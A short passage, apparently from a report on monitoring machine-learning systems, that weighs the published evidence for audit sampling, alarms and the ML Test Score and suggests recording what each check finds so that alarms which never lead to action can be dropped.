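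Audit sampling has the firmest basis, since anyone can check the mathematics. The evidence for alarms is much weaker. Of the 78 publications in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation, and most of these were vendors' websites. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put principles for responsible AI into practice, and likewise found many designs and prototypes but few trials in realistic operation. The evidence for the ML Test Score shows that many teams at Google thought the tests worth doing, but not how many failures the tests prevented.

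The company can collect some of the missing evidence itself by recording what each alarm, test and audit finds and how many hours it takes. After a year, it can drop an alarm that has never led to action, if a drill shows that another alarm would catch the same fault.
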